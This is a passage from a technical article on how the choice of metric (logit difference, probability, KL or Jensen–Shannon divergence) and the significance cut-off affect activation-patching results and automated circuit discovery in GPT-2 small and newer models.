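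This would also explain why switching the metric made more difference with token replacement. The ratio in probability was 3.5 times the ratio in logit difference with token replacement and 2.3 times with noise. Token replacement probably left the right answer less likely than noise did, as it did on IOI prompts, and when a probability is near zero, it grows almost exponentially with the logit. Zhang and Nanda did not test this explanation. If it is right, the two metrics are compatible, because the middle tokens have as much influence in total as the last token, but the last token's influence is concentrated in fewer places.

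### The heads detected with each metric

The table shows the attention heads that Zhang and Nanda detected with token replacement, using their cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean effect.

| Task and corrupted tokens | Logit difference | KL divergence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second mention of the subject | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7 |
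| IOI, both names in the first clause | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Docstring completion | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 |
| Greater-than | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1; negative: 10.7 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |

On every task, each positive head detected with probability is also detected with KL divergence, and each one detected with KL divergence is also detected with logit difference. The choice of metric therefore affects how many lower-ranked heads are detected more than it affects which heads rank highest.

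#### Indirect object identification

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject, all three metrics identified the same five positive heads: the induction head 5.5, three of the four S-Inhibition heads, and the Name Mover 9.9. The only difference was the negative head 11.10, which the probability metric did not detect because a probability can't fall below zero.

Zhang and Nanda found the other two Name Movers, 9.6 and 10.0, only when they replaced both names in the first clause with unrelated ones. With that replacement, the S-Inhibition heads disappeared from every list. So changing the corrupted tokens altered the result much more than changing the metric did.

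The metrics also disagreed with each other more under this corruption. Logit difference identified all three Name Movers and both negative heads, while probability identified only head 9.9. Someone who used probability would have concluded that a single head copies the name. KL divergence identified the three Name Movers but neither negative head. Probability misses negative heads because it can't fall below zero, but KL divergence has no upper limit, so it must have missed them for another reason. Zhang and Nanda don't explain this result.

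#### Docstring completion

This task uses a small transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. The prompt defines a Python function and begins its docstring, the text that documents it. The docstring describes two of the function's arguments in order and stops where the next argument's name belongs. The model gets this name right 56% of the time. Zhang and Nanda replaced that argument's name in the function definition with a random word and patched every head at every token position on 200 prompts.

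Heads 3.0 and 3.6, patched at the last position, appeared under every metric, whether the corruption was noise or token replacement, and usually had the largest effects. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had earlier found that these two heads move the argument's name to the output. A few heads on the other tasks also appeared under every metric with both kinds of corruption. On IOI, these were 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7, when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject. On greater-than, they were 7.10 and 9.1.

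With token replacement, only logit difference also identified three first-layer heads (0.0, 0.1 and 0.5) at the position where the function definition names the argument. These heads would be useful leads for tracing how the name gets from the definition to the output, while the probability results contain only the final step.

However, a longer list of heads isn't always better. With noise, logit difference gave eight heads at these two positions, two early heads elsewhere and four negative heads, but Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results on this task as quite noisy for every metric except probability. Probability gave the same two heads as before. It was less sensitive both to real contributors and to whatever the noise had disturbed.

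#### Greater-than

For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01 and averaged over 300 prompts. Patching identified heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 under all three metrics, and also head 6.9 under logit difference and KL divergence. Earlier studies by Hanna and colleagues and by Conmy and colleagues had found all four heads.

Head 10.4 appeared only under logit difference, and this may be an artefact of how the score was calculated. The score was the sum of the logits of all later years minus the sum for all earlier years, and these sets usually differ in size. After a start year ending in 32, there are 67 later endings and 32 earlier ones, so a head that raised the logit of every year by 0.1 would add 3.5 to the score without making the model favour later years. Head 10.4 may do more than this, but we can't tell from the score.

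Only KL divergence gave a negative head here, 10.7, which is also one of the Negative Name Movers on IOI. Head 10.7 is the only head in the table that does not appear under logit difference.

### Noise can change the sign

The metrics disagreed on whether a head's effect was positive or negative only once, and that was with noise rather than token replacement. In the greater-than experiment, head 6.1 counted as positive with probability and KL divergence but as negative with logit difference. Zhang and Nanda call the noise results on this task extremely noisy, so the disagreement may be due to chance.

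But a head could produce both results. Suppose a patch raises the logits of the three most likely valid years by 1 each and lowers those of the other 64 by 0.1 each. The sum of the logits falls by 3.4, but the total probability of valid years rises if those three years had most of that probability.

On IOI with noise, the metrics disagreed about four heads:

| Head | Logit difference | KL divergence | Probability |
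|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Not detected | Negative | Negative |
| 3.0 | Positive | Not detected | Positive |
| 8.10 | Positive | Not detected | Not detected |
| 9.9 | Positive | Not detected | Not detected |

Logit difference also gave head 0.10 a negative effect, but a smaller one. Wang and colleagues found evidence that this head helps. On clean prompts, it attends from the second mention of the subject to the first and signals that the name has occurred twice. Zhang and Nanda found that this attention pattern largely disappeared when they added noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embeddings directly.

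None of the three metrics gave the sign expected from the head's normal role, though with logit difference the error was too small to reach the cut-off. Comparing metrics would not have solved this, because the corruption had disturbed the head that the experiment was meant to measure.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the cut-off?

A cut-off of two standard deviations depends on the effects of all the heads, so one very strong head can raise it above the effect of a moderate one. As a result, the list of heads found with one metric can contain the list found with another, even when both metrics rank the heads identically. This happens in the earlier example, where the corrupted run has a logit difference of −5 and three heads raise it by 1, 2 and 4, if we assume that the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small have no effect.

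| | Logit difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.05 | 0.22 points |
| Standard deviation | 0.38 | 2.20 points |
| Cut-off for positive heads | 0.81 | 4.62 points |
| Weakest head | 1, detected | 1.1 points, missed |
| Middle head | 2, detected | 4.1 points, missed |
| Strongest head | 4, detected | 26.2 points, detected |

Both metrics rank the heads in the same order, but the rule detects only one head with probability and three with the other metric. Probability enlarges the strongest effect, which increases the standard deviation and raises the cut-off above the other two effects. This may be why Zhang and Nanda detected only head 9.9 under probability when they replaced both names in the first clause. A list of the top three heads might have shown no disagreement between the metrics.

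Logit difference can have the same problem. If the strongest head in the example had an effect of 12 instead of 4, the cut-off in logits would rise to 2.1 and the rule would miss the other two heads, even though nothing about them had changed.

The rule can also detect heads by chance. If the effects of 144 heads were random and normally distributed, six or seven would fall more than two standard deviations from the mean, about as many as Zhang and Nanda detected when they corrupted the second mention of the subject. But all seven heads that they detected with logit difference belong to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, and seven heads picked at random would all belong to it only about three times in a million.

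*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B on 160 pairs of prompts, and scores each patch by the logit difference and by the log-probability of each answer separately. It uses a different rule to decide whether an effect is significant. It draws 160 pairs at random with replacement, computes the mean effect, and repeats this 10,000 times. The effect is significant if the range containing the middle 95% of these means excludes zero.

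This bootstrap rule tests whether an effect is reliably different from zero across prompts, while the rule of two standard deviations tests whether it is unusually large compared with other components. Head 11.10 on IOI might well have passed the bootstrap rule even with probability as the metric, because its patch removed nearly three quarters of the correct name's remaining probability. But a tiny effect can also pass the bootstrap rule if it is consistent across prompts. The paper doesn't correct for testing many layers, so about two of the 36 could pass by chance on any one score.

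#### Rounding errors in small KL scores

Rounding errors can cause some disagreements near a cut-off. If a patch hardly changes the output, its KL divergence is a tiny number computed from much larger terms that almost cancel, so the rounding error can be larger than the divergence itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured how much this affects circuit discovery. They disabled the connections between components one at a time, scored each by the KL divergence from the clean output, and compared the standard calculation with a much more precise one.

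| Task and model | Wrong scores, 32-bit | Correct top 1,000, 32-bit | Correct top 1,000, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 46% | 100% | 70% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 100% | 38% |

A score counted as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off. At 32-bit precision, the default, the errors were in scores below about $10^{-6}$, so they changed which small connections passed a low threshold but did not change the top 1,000. At 16-bit precision, which saves memory in larger models, they also changed the top of the ranking. Yang and colleagues removed nearly all of these errors by calculating the divergence directly from the logits instead of from rounded probabilities. Experimenters should check the precision before interpreting a component that appears under logit difference but not under KL divergence.

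### Comparisons in newer models

Two studies from 2026 compare metrics in newer models, and both report more agreement than disagreement. Each covers only one narrow setting.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-0.5B solves 32 mathematical word problems. Their clean prompts contain an example with worked reasoning, while the example in their corrupted prompts gives only the answer. They took a head's output at each token of the model's reasoning and patched it into the corrupted run at the position where the answer begins. For each part of speech in the reasoning, such as verbs or numbers, they chose the three best heads, then merged the lists.

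Dura and colleagues made one list of heads using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds 0.69 nats, and another using the normalised gap between the right answer's logit and the largest other logit. On average, 56.4% of the heads that appeared on at least one list appeared on both. If the lists were the same length, they shared about 72% of their heads. The metrics agreed much less when Dura and colleagues injected random activations instead of real ones, with the 56.4% figure falling to 7.5%.

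The heads on which the lists differed seem to have made little practical difference. The model solved 21 of the 32 problems when it wrote out its reasoning. It solved none when Dura and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the heads they had chosen by divergence, and two when they zeroed those chosen by logit gap. It solved 12 when they zeroed the same number of random heads.

This test is only a rough check on the lists. The heads that responded most to random activations also did a lot of damage, leaving four or nine problems solved depending on the metric, so some of the selected heads may simply be sensitive to any disturbance. The rankings were probably noisy too, because patching a single head never changed the output much.

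The other study, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found closer agreement in a model with 8 billion parameters. It compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. The researchers kept the prompt fixed and copied a component's weights from the trained model into the base model, rather than copying activations between prompts. They also ran a version of activation patching between the two models.

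The usual metric was how closely the residual stream at one chosen layer matched a direction that represents the instruction. As a check, the search was repeated in Llama-3.1-8B, on the task of answering entirely in capital letters, with KL divergence from the trained model's output as the metric. The two metrics produced nearly identical maps and shared most of the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons.

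This agreement is partly due to how Sun and colleagues chose the layer for the internal score. They added the direction at different layers and picked the one where it best restored the behaviour, so the score was selected for its link to the output and should agree with a score based on the output. Still, the result shows that a metric taken from inside the model and one taken from the whole output distribution can identify the same components.

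### What does a disagreement prove?

When two metrics give different lists, there is no independent way to tell which list is right. Researchers usually check the lists against published circuits, but those also came from patching experiments. Wang and colleagues relied on logit difference for IOI, so recommending that metric because it recovers their heads is partly circular. The greater-than result is less circular because Hanna and colleagues used a score based on probability, yet head 6.9 from their circuit appeared under logit difference and KL divergence but not under plain probability. However, this is only one head, and the different cut-offs may explain the result.

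Evidence that doesn't depend on the output metric is more useful. The attention pattern of head 0.10 showed that noise had disturbed the head, which no output score could have shown. Directly comparing the vectors that the Negative Name Movers write with the directions of the two names confirms that these heads oppose the right answer, so probability misses a real effect when it doesn't detect them.

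In other cases, both metrics can be right because they measure different things. In factual recall, probability is the natural choice for finding which patch does most to make the model output "Paris". Logit difference is better for finding everything that helps the model choose between "Paris" and "Kyoto". The ratios of 4.33 and 1.22 are compatible because they answer these two different questions. It would be a mistake to report either ratio as the importance of the last subject token without naming the metric.

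Different lists don't necessarily mean different mechanisms, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the copied tokens were in the training data and ran each extraction three times. The circuits contained different connections, even when the tokens were equally common. But connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others, and in the models above 70 million parameters, a core set of connections shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

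Bayat Makou and colleagues did not vary the metric, but their result suggests a baseline for studies that do. If two runs with the same metric give different lists, only the extra disagreement between metrics needs explaining. To test whether their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components. Their analysis then found circuits that differed in function as well as in structure.

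The same kind of test could resolve many cases where two metrics give different results. An experimenter can build a circuit from each metric's list and score both circuits with both metrics. If the circuits perform equally well, the lists probably contain different parts of one redundant mechanism. If each circuit does well only on the metric that produced it, the metrics are measuring different aspects of the behaviour.

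Sun and colleagues resolved a similar conflict between activation patching and weight patching, which gave lists of components with little overlap even though both used the same internal score. They disabled the components on each list in the trained model, then restored them in the base model. Disabling a few of the heads found by activation patching badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring those heads recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons found by weight patching recovered much more. Sun and colleagues concluded that the heads pass on a signal that the neurons help to create, so both lists were informative.

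## When is it better to compare the whole output distribution with KL divergence?

KL divergence is the better metric for testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's full output distribution, or when there is no obvious pair of right and wrong answers. It is less suited to finding the components behind one narrow choice, such as "Mary" or "John", because it also responds to changes in all the other tokens. Conmy and colleagues, who used it in an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically, make the main argument for it.

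### What counts as a match

KL divergence rewards a match on every token, weighted by the token's clean probability. To see how much of a divergence concerns the IOI task, we can split the vocabulary into the two names and everything else. Let $P_N$ be the clean run's total probability for the two names. The divergence is then a sum of three terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = D_{\text{name or not}} + P_N \, D_{\text{between names}} + (1 - P_N) \, D_{\text{between other tokens}}$$

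For a given clean run, the logit difference determines the divergence between the names but doesn't affect the other two terms. In the four-token example, the patched run had a divergence of 0.974 nats, of which 0.938 came from the split between "Mary" and "John" and 0.036 from the lower total probability of the two names. The last term was zero because the patch didn't change the odds of "the" against "it".

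KL divergence measures how closely a circuit's output distribution matches the full model's, so a circuit gets credit for reproducing the model's mistakes. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested a search method on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where the true circuit is known. The method looks for a small set of neurons that matches the full model's output distribution. One model got only 42% of its answers right, and the method found a circuit that fully reproduced its behaviour, including its errors.

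For the same reason, KL divergence penalises a circuit that does the task better than the model, as it does one that does it worse, though not equally. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the clean logit difference is 3. A circuit with a logit difference of 1 has a divergence of 0.17 nats, while one with a logit difference of 5 has a divergence of 0.05. The clean run already gives "Mary" a probability of 95%, so overshooting can only take away the 5% that belonged to "John". The logit difference would have to reach about 15 for the divergence to match that of a circuit with no preference between the names.

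### Helpful and harmful components can look the same

In a noising experiment, the divergence starts at zero, so any patch that changes the output raises it, whether the patch removes a component that helps the right answer or one that hurts it. In a denoising experiment, it starts above zero, so a patch can raise or lower the divergence. The table shows four patches that each change the logit difference by 1, again with two possible answers.

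| Patch | Logit difference | Change in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Noising a helpful component | 3 to 2 | +0.03 |
| Noising a harmful component | 3 to 4 | +0.02 |
| Denoising a helpful component | −3 to −2 | −0.87 |
| Denoising a harmful component | −3 to −4 | +0.92 |

Experimenters who use KL divergence with noising therefore need a second score, such as the logit difference, to tell the first two cases apart. With denoising, the sign is usually informative, although experimenters have still missed negative heads in single-component sweeps with KL divergence.

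The noising effects are also much smaller. Near its minimum, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits, so a change of 0.1 raises it by about 0.0002 nats. The gradient is zero at the minimum, which also matters for gradient-based estimates of patching effects.

### How ACDC prunes a model

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works on edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. Each component receives the outputs of all earlier ones through the residual stream, so GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when a head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

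ACDC starts with the full model, $G$, and removes edges to leave a smaller circuit, $H$. It works backwards from the output, and for each edge it does the following:

1. Cut the edge temporarily by replacing the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted run. All the edges cut earlier stay cut.
2. Run the circuit on the clean prompts and calculate its average KL divergence from the full model.
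3. Leave the edge out for good if the divergence rose by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise, put it back.

As a formula, ACDC removes the edge if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

This procedure applies noising repeatedly. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. With a threshold of 0.0575 and 50 IOI prompts, a simplified version that didn't separate queries, keys and values took eight minutes and kept nine attention heads. All nine belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

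Because the divergence is so flat near zero, the order in which ACDC tests the edges can affect the result. Suppose there are two possible answers with a logit difference of 3, and ten edges each contribute 0.1 of that difference. Cutting the first edge raises the divergence by 0.0002 nats, but cutting the tenth after the other nine raises it by 0.007. With a threshold between these values, ACDC would cut the first few edges and keep the rest, although all ten contribute equally. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order changed their results.

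### Circuits that outperform the model

Their main objection to logit difference is that a circuit can score higher than the model it is supposed to explain. This happens easily when the model has negative components, such as heads that lower the correct name's logit. Removing those heads raises the logit difference, so a search that maximises logit difference will favour removing them.

An early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference on IOI prompts was unstable for this reason. Within a single run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the full IOI circuit. In later experiments, some very small circuits reached more than 15. These circuits give the right answer with far more confidence than GPT-2 small does, so they are poor descriptions of how it works.

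A search that maximises the logit difference will also discard any edge that only harms the answer, whatever positive threshold is used, because cutting such an edge always improves the score. Consistent with this, ACDC did not find the Negative Name Movers at any threshold when it used logit difference. With KL divergence it found them, but only after the threshold was lowered to about 0.004. That run kept 443 edges, some of them attached to heads that are not in the published circuit.

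A search could instead try to match the model's logit difference. Conmy and colleagues considered removing an edge whenever doing so moves the circuit's logit difference no more than $\tau$ further from the model's. They found this unstable too, because the same edge can look useful or harmful depending on what the search has already removed. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 and an edge contributes 1. If the circuit's logit difference is also 3, removing the edge lowers it to 2, which is further from the model's. If earlier removals have raised it to 5, removing the same edge lowers it to 4, which is closer to the model's, so the search discards the edge.

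KL divergence only partly avoids this problem, because it is also a matching score. With two possible answers and one prompt, it depends only on the logit difference and is lowest at the clean value, so cutting the useful edge would also improve the score when the circuit's logit difference is 5. Its advantage is that it compares more of the output. If a circuit has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts where the model has 3 on both, its average logit difference matches the model's exactly. The average KL divergence is still 0.11 nats, because errors on different prompts cannot cancel.

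Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem, in which a circuit that contains half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the model's full performance. For example, if the helpful components add 6 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 3, the full model's total is 3, and half of the helpful components alone would give the same total. They call this problem unsolved and mention KL divergence as a proposed remedy. KL divergence can detect such a circuit if the missing components also affect other tokens, or if their effects vary between prompts. If neither is true, the outputs are the same, and no metric based on them can distinguish the partial circuit from the full one.

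A third rule removes an edge only if the logit difference changes by less than $\tau$ in either direction. This keeps harmful components, because removing one also changes the logit difference. But on IOI, this rule recovered the published circuit less well than maximising the logit difference did, and much less well than KL divergence did.

### Does KL divergence recover published circuits better?

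Conmy and colleagues tested this by treating circuit discovery as a classification problem. For each threshold, they calculated the share of the published circuit's edges that the search kept (the true-positive rate) and the share of all other edges that it kept (the false-positive rate). They then plotted one rate against the other. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for random guessing.

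"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with two other methods. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then keeps the highest-ranked ones. The task metric was logit difference for IOI and docstring completion, and probability difference for greater-than.

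| Method | Task | AUC with KL divergence | AUC with the task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| ACDC | Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| ACDC | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| SP | IOI | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| SP | Greater-than | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| SP | Docstring | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| HISP | IOI | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| HISP | Greater-than | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| HISP | Docstring | 0.805 | 0.821 |

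For ACDC, KL divergence was much better than the task metric on two tasks and slightly better on the third. HISP did better with the task metric on all three tasks, and SP did so on two. But the task metric's leads were all less than 0.05, while KL divergence led by more than 0.1 in three cases. These results support KL divergence as the safer choice for ACDC, but they don't show that it is the better metric for circuit discovery in general.

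The AUC of 0.461 for greater-than also looks worse than it is. In one of the paper's best-known results, ACDC selected 68 edges for this task, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. That run used probability difference, not KL divergence, and the 68 edges are only about a quarter of the 262 in the published circuit. A search can be very precise at one threshold and still have a low AUC, because the AUC covers the whole range of thresholds and Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between the points they had measured.

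#### The docstring exception

Conmy and colleagues say that KL divergence worked fairly well on every task except docstring completion, where ACDC did better with the task metric. In the table, however, ACDC's AUC for docstring completion is slightly higher with KL divergence. Their claim does fit a second set of experiments, in which they replaced activations with zeros instead of corrupted values and ACDC scored 0.929 on docstring completion with the task metric and 0.906 with KL divergence.

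They also scored several docstring circuits on both metrics, which is more informative than either AUC:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Published heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
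| Published heads with selected connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The AUCs were calculated using the 37-edge circuit in the last row as the correct answer. That circuit favours the wrong argument name by 1.6 logits on average, so it doesn't do the task. The 34-edge circuit that ACDC found with KL divergence closely resembles it and fails in the same way. A high AUC on this task therefore shows that a search found a circuit similar to the earlier researchers' one, but not that the circuit works.

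The circuit that ACDC found with logit difference beats both published versions on both scores, and it has far fewer edges than the 464-edge version. ACDC's logit-difference circuit can't be compared directly with the two KL circuits because all three differ in size. The 258-edge circuit has a higher logit difference than the full model, so a search based on KL divergence can also produce a circuit that exceeds the model's logit difference.

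For the induction task, Conmy and colleagues had no published edge list to compare with, so they plotted each circuit's KL divergence against its number of edges. When they scored the same circuits by negative log-probability, the plots looked very similar. The two metrics may differ little on a task where most of the interest is in one predictable token.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the task

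Heimersheim and Nanda object that KL divergence also tracks "lots of variation we may not care about". In IOI, GPT-2 small assigns about half its probability to tokens other than the correct name. The next table shows how much this can matter, using invented probabilities for a model with a vocabulary of only four tokens.

| Run | Mary | John | the | them | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
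| Clean | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Patch A | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.18 | 0.041 |
| Patch B | 0.415 | 0.085 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 0.041 |

Patch A swaps the probabilities of "the" and "them" and has no effect on the names. Patch B halves the logit difference between the names. KL divergence gives both patches the same score, so a search for the IOI circuit using KL divergence would rank a component that chooses between "the" and "them" as highly as one that accounts for half the logit difference between the names.

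A corruption that only swaps the names reduces this problem, as it does for the all-names head, because a component that chooses between "the" and "them" should then have nearly the same output in both runs. Experimenters can also calculate the divergence between the two names alone, which is the middle part of the three-part sum above. But they then have to choose the answers in advance, which removes one of the main advantages of KL divergence.

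The same issue arises when the output has many tokens. Mondorf and colleagues studied circuits for ten string-editing operations, including "copy", which repeats a sequence, and "echo", which repeats it and then adds the last symbol again. A circuit for "copy" gives the right output for "echo" at every position until the extra symbol. Averaging over all positions makes this circuit look good for "echo", even though it fails at the only token that distinguishes the two tasks. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also report an average over only the positions where the two tasks require different outputs.

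Conmy and colleagues restricted the positions they measured in their induction experiment too. They used 40 text sequences of 300 tokens each, but measured KL divergence only where the model had to complete a pair of tokens that had already appeared together. At other positions, the divergence would mostly have reflected ordinary language modelling.

### Infinite and unstable values

Softmax probabilities are always above zero in theory, but a computer rounds very small ones down to zero, an error called underflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to a token whose logit is roughly 100 below the highest one. If the clean run gives that token a nonzero probability, the formula divides by zero and the KL divergence is infinite.

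Wu and colleagues, who studied why circuit discovery gives varying results (2026), often got infinite KL divergences with the model Pythia-160M, even after switching to 64-bit arithmetic. They left KL divergence out of their main results, although the experiments they ran with it supported the same conclusions. Yang and colleagues calculated the divergence directly from the logits to remove rounding errors. This should also avoid most of the infinities, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is an ordinary number such as −150.

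A second problem appears when the clean run gives its answer a probability close to 1. The divergence is then roughly $-\log q$, where $q$ is the patched run's probability for that same answer. Suppose two patches both change the model's answer, but one leaves the original answer with a probability of 0.7% and the other leaves it with 0.0000002%. The divergences are about 5 and 20 nats, so the second patch looks four times as strong even though both patches change the answer.

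Jia, Benton and Easley found signs of this instability in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a study of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning or comes straight from the prompt, they stopped the answer tokens from attending to either the prompt or the reasoning, rather than copying activations. They then measured the KL divergence from the normal answer distribution.

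In a model trained to repair faulty code, the divergence caused by blocking the prompt depended heavily on the model's certainty, and it rose and fell irregularly as that certainty changed. A gradient-based measure varied much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues conclude that when the output is almost deterministic, a large divergence may reflect the shape of the distributions more than the model's reliance on the prompt.

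They also checked their measures by comparing two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. They selected questions on which adding a hint changed the model's answer, and asked four other language models to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The judges found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for the DeepSeek model. Blocking the reasoning should therefore have affected Qwen3-8B more, but KL divergence showed a larger effect on the DeepSeek model. The measures based on gradients and entropy matched the judges' ranking. That ranking is an imperfect standard, because a model can acknowledge a hint without relying on its written reasoning.

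Very large values also distort averages. If a patch has no effect on 99 prompts and a divergence of 20 nats on the hundredth, the average is 0.2 nats. A patch that lowered the logit difference from 3 to 1 on every prompt, as in the earlier example, would have a smaller average of 0.17 nats.

KL divergence has no upper limit, so its raw values are also hard to compare between tasks. In the ACDC experiments, the published IOI circuit kept 79% of the model's logit difference and had a divergence of 0.44 nats. The published greater-than circuit kept a slightly higher percentage of the probability difference, 86%, but its divergence was 0.078 nats, less than a fifth as large.

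### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Mondorf and colleagues wanted to compare circuits across their ten tasks, so they replaced KL divergence with a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the measure that Dura and colleagues used to choose attention heads, divided by its maximum. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = (P + Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2 \log 2}\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)\right)$$

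The average always gives a token at least half of the probability that $P$ or $Q$ gives it. No ratio in the formula can therefore exceed 2, so no logarithm can exceed $\log 2$, and the result lies between 0 and 1 even if one distribution gives a token zero probability. The formula is also symmetric, which avoids confusion over the direction of KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues weight each token by the full model's probability, while Mondorf and colleagues weight it by the circuit's. On the patched run of the original four-token example, the first version gives 0.97 nats and the second gives 1.31.

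Mondorf and colleagues report $1 - \mathrm{JSD}_{\text{norm}}$, so that 1 means a perfect match. For two of the tasks, they varied how strongly the search favoured small circuits, and gave both scores for each result:

| KL divergence, "copy" | Score, "copy" | KL divergence, "repeat" | Score, "repeat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.180 | 0.228 | 4.478 | 0.106 |
| 0.687 | 0.833 | 0.737 | 0.734 |
| 0.120 | 0.943 | 0.121 | 0.951 |
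| 0.015 | 0.992 | 0.026 | 0.982 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.013 | 0.994 |

Within each task, KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence rank the five circuits identically. Jensen–Shannon mainly makes the numbers easier to read and stops extreme cases from dominating an average. But it saturates, so once two distributions barely overlap, making them more different hardly changes the score.

The corrupted run can also score above 0. In the original four-token example, it scores 0.37 because it gives "the" and "it" the same probabilities as the clean run and still gives "Mary" a little probability. The patched run scores 0.65, but more than half of that score was there before the patch. Reporting only the 0.65 could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the patch had restored two thirds of the behaviour.

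### Dividing by the divergence of an empty circuit

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses a score that does have a meaningful zero. The paper trains a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges, and scores each circuit as

$$f = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{D_{\mathrm{KL,\,cut}}}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL,\,cut}}$ is the divergence when every edge carries its corrupted activation. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a circuit with no edges. In the four-token example, it is $1 - 0.97/2.37 = 0.59$, the same as the normalised effect calculated earlier.

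A score of zero means that a model does as badly as if every edge had been cut, which makes control experiments easy to interpret. When Khadka cut the discovered circuits out of the full model, the scores on seven tasks fell to between −0.05 and 0.04. The score has no lower limit, and it is negative when a damaged model's output is further from the clean output than the corrupted run's is. The score also doesn't prevent underflow. It depends on the corruption too, because a corrupted prompt that changes the output more increases the denominator, which gives a higher score to a circuit with the same remaining divergence.

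Khadka also compared logit difference with KL divergence for ranking edges, using a gradient-based method. The comparison measured how many of the top-ranked edges a circuit needed to reach a score of 0.9, with the score based on KL divergence. On five of the ten tasks, the two rankings needed the same number of edges. Logit difference did better on three, including IOI, where it needed 1,000 edges instead of 1,500. KL divergence did better only on naming the capitals of countries, and on the remaining task neither ranking reached 0.9 within 3,000 edges. So even an experimenter who wants to match the whole distribution may do well to choose the edges by logit difference and use KL divergence to judge the finished circuit.

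## How should effects be normalised and averaged across prompts?

The safest method is to average the raw effects over all prompts and then divide by the average gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If you instead divide each prompt's effect by its own gap before averaging, a few prompts with very small gaps can dominate the average.

### What 0 and 1 stand for

In denoising, the normalised effect is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch closes. In noising, the same fraction gives the share of the behaviour that survives the patch, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share that the patch destroys:

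$$1 - E_{\text{norm}} = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, patching the four S-Inhibition heads lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. If the average is −3.55 on prompts with the names swapped, as symmetry suggests, the drop was 6.71 of a possible 7.10 logits, or about 95%.

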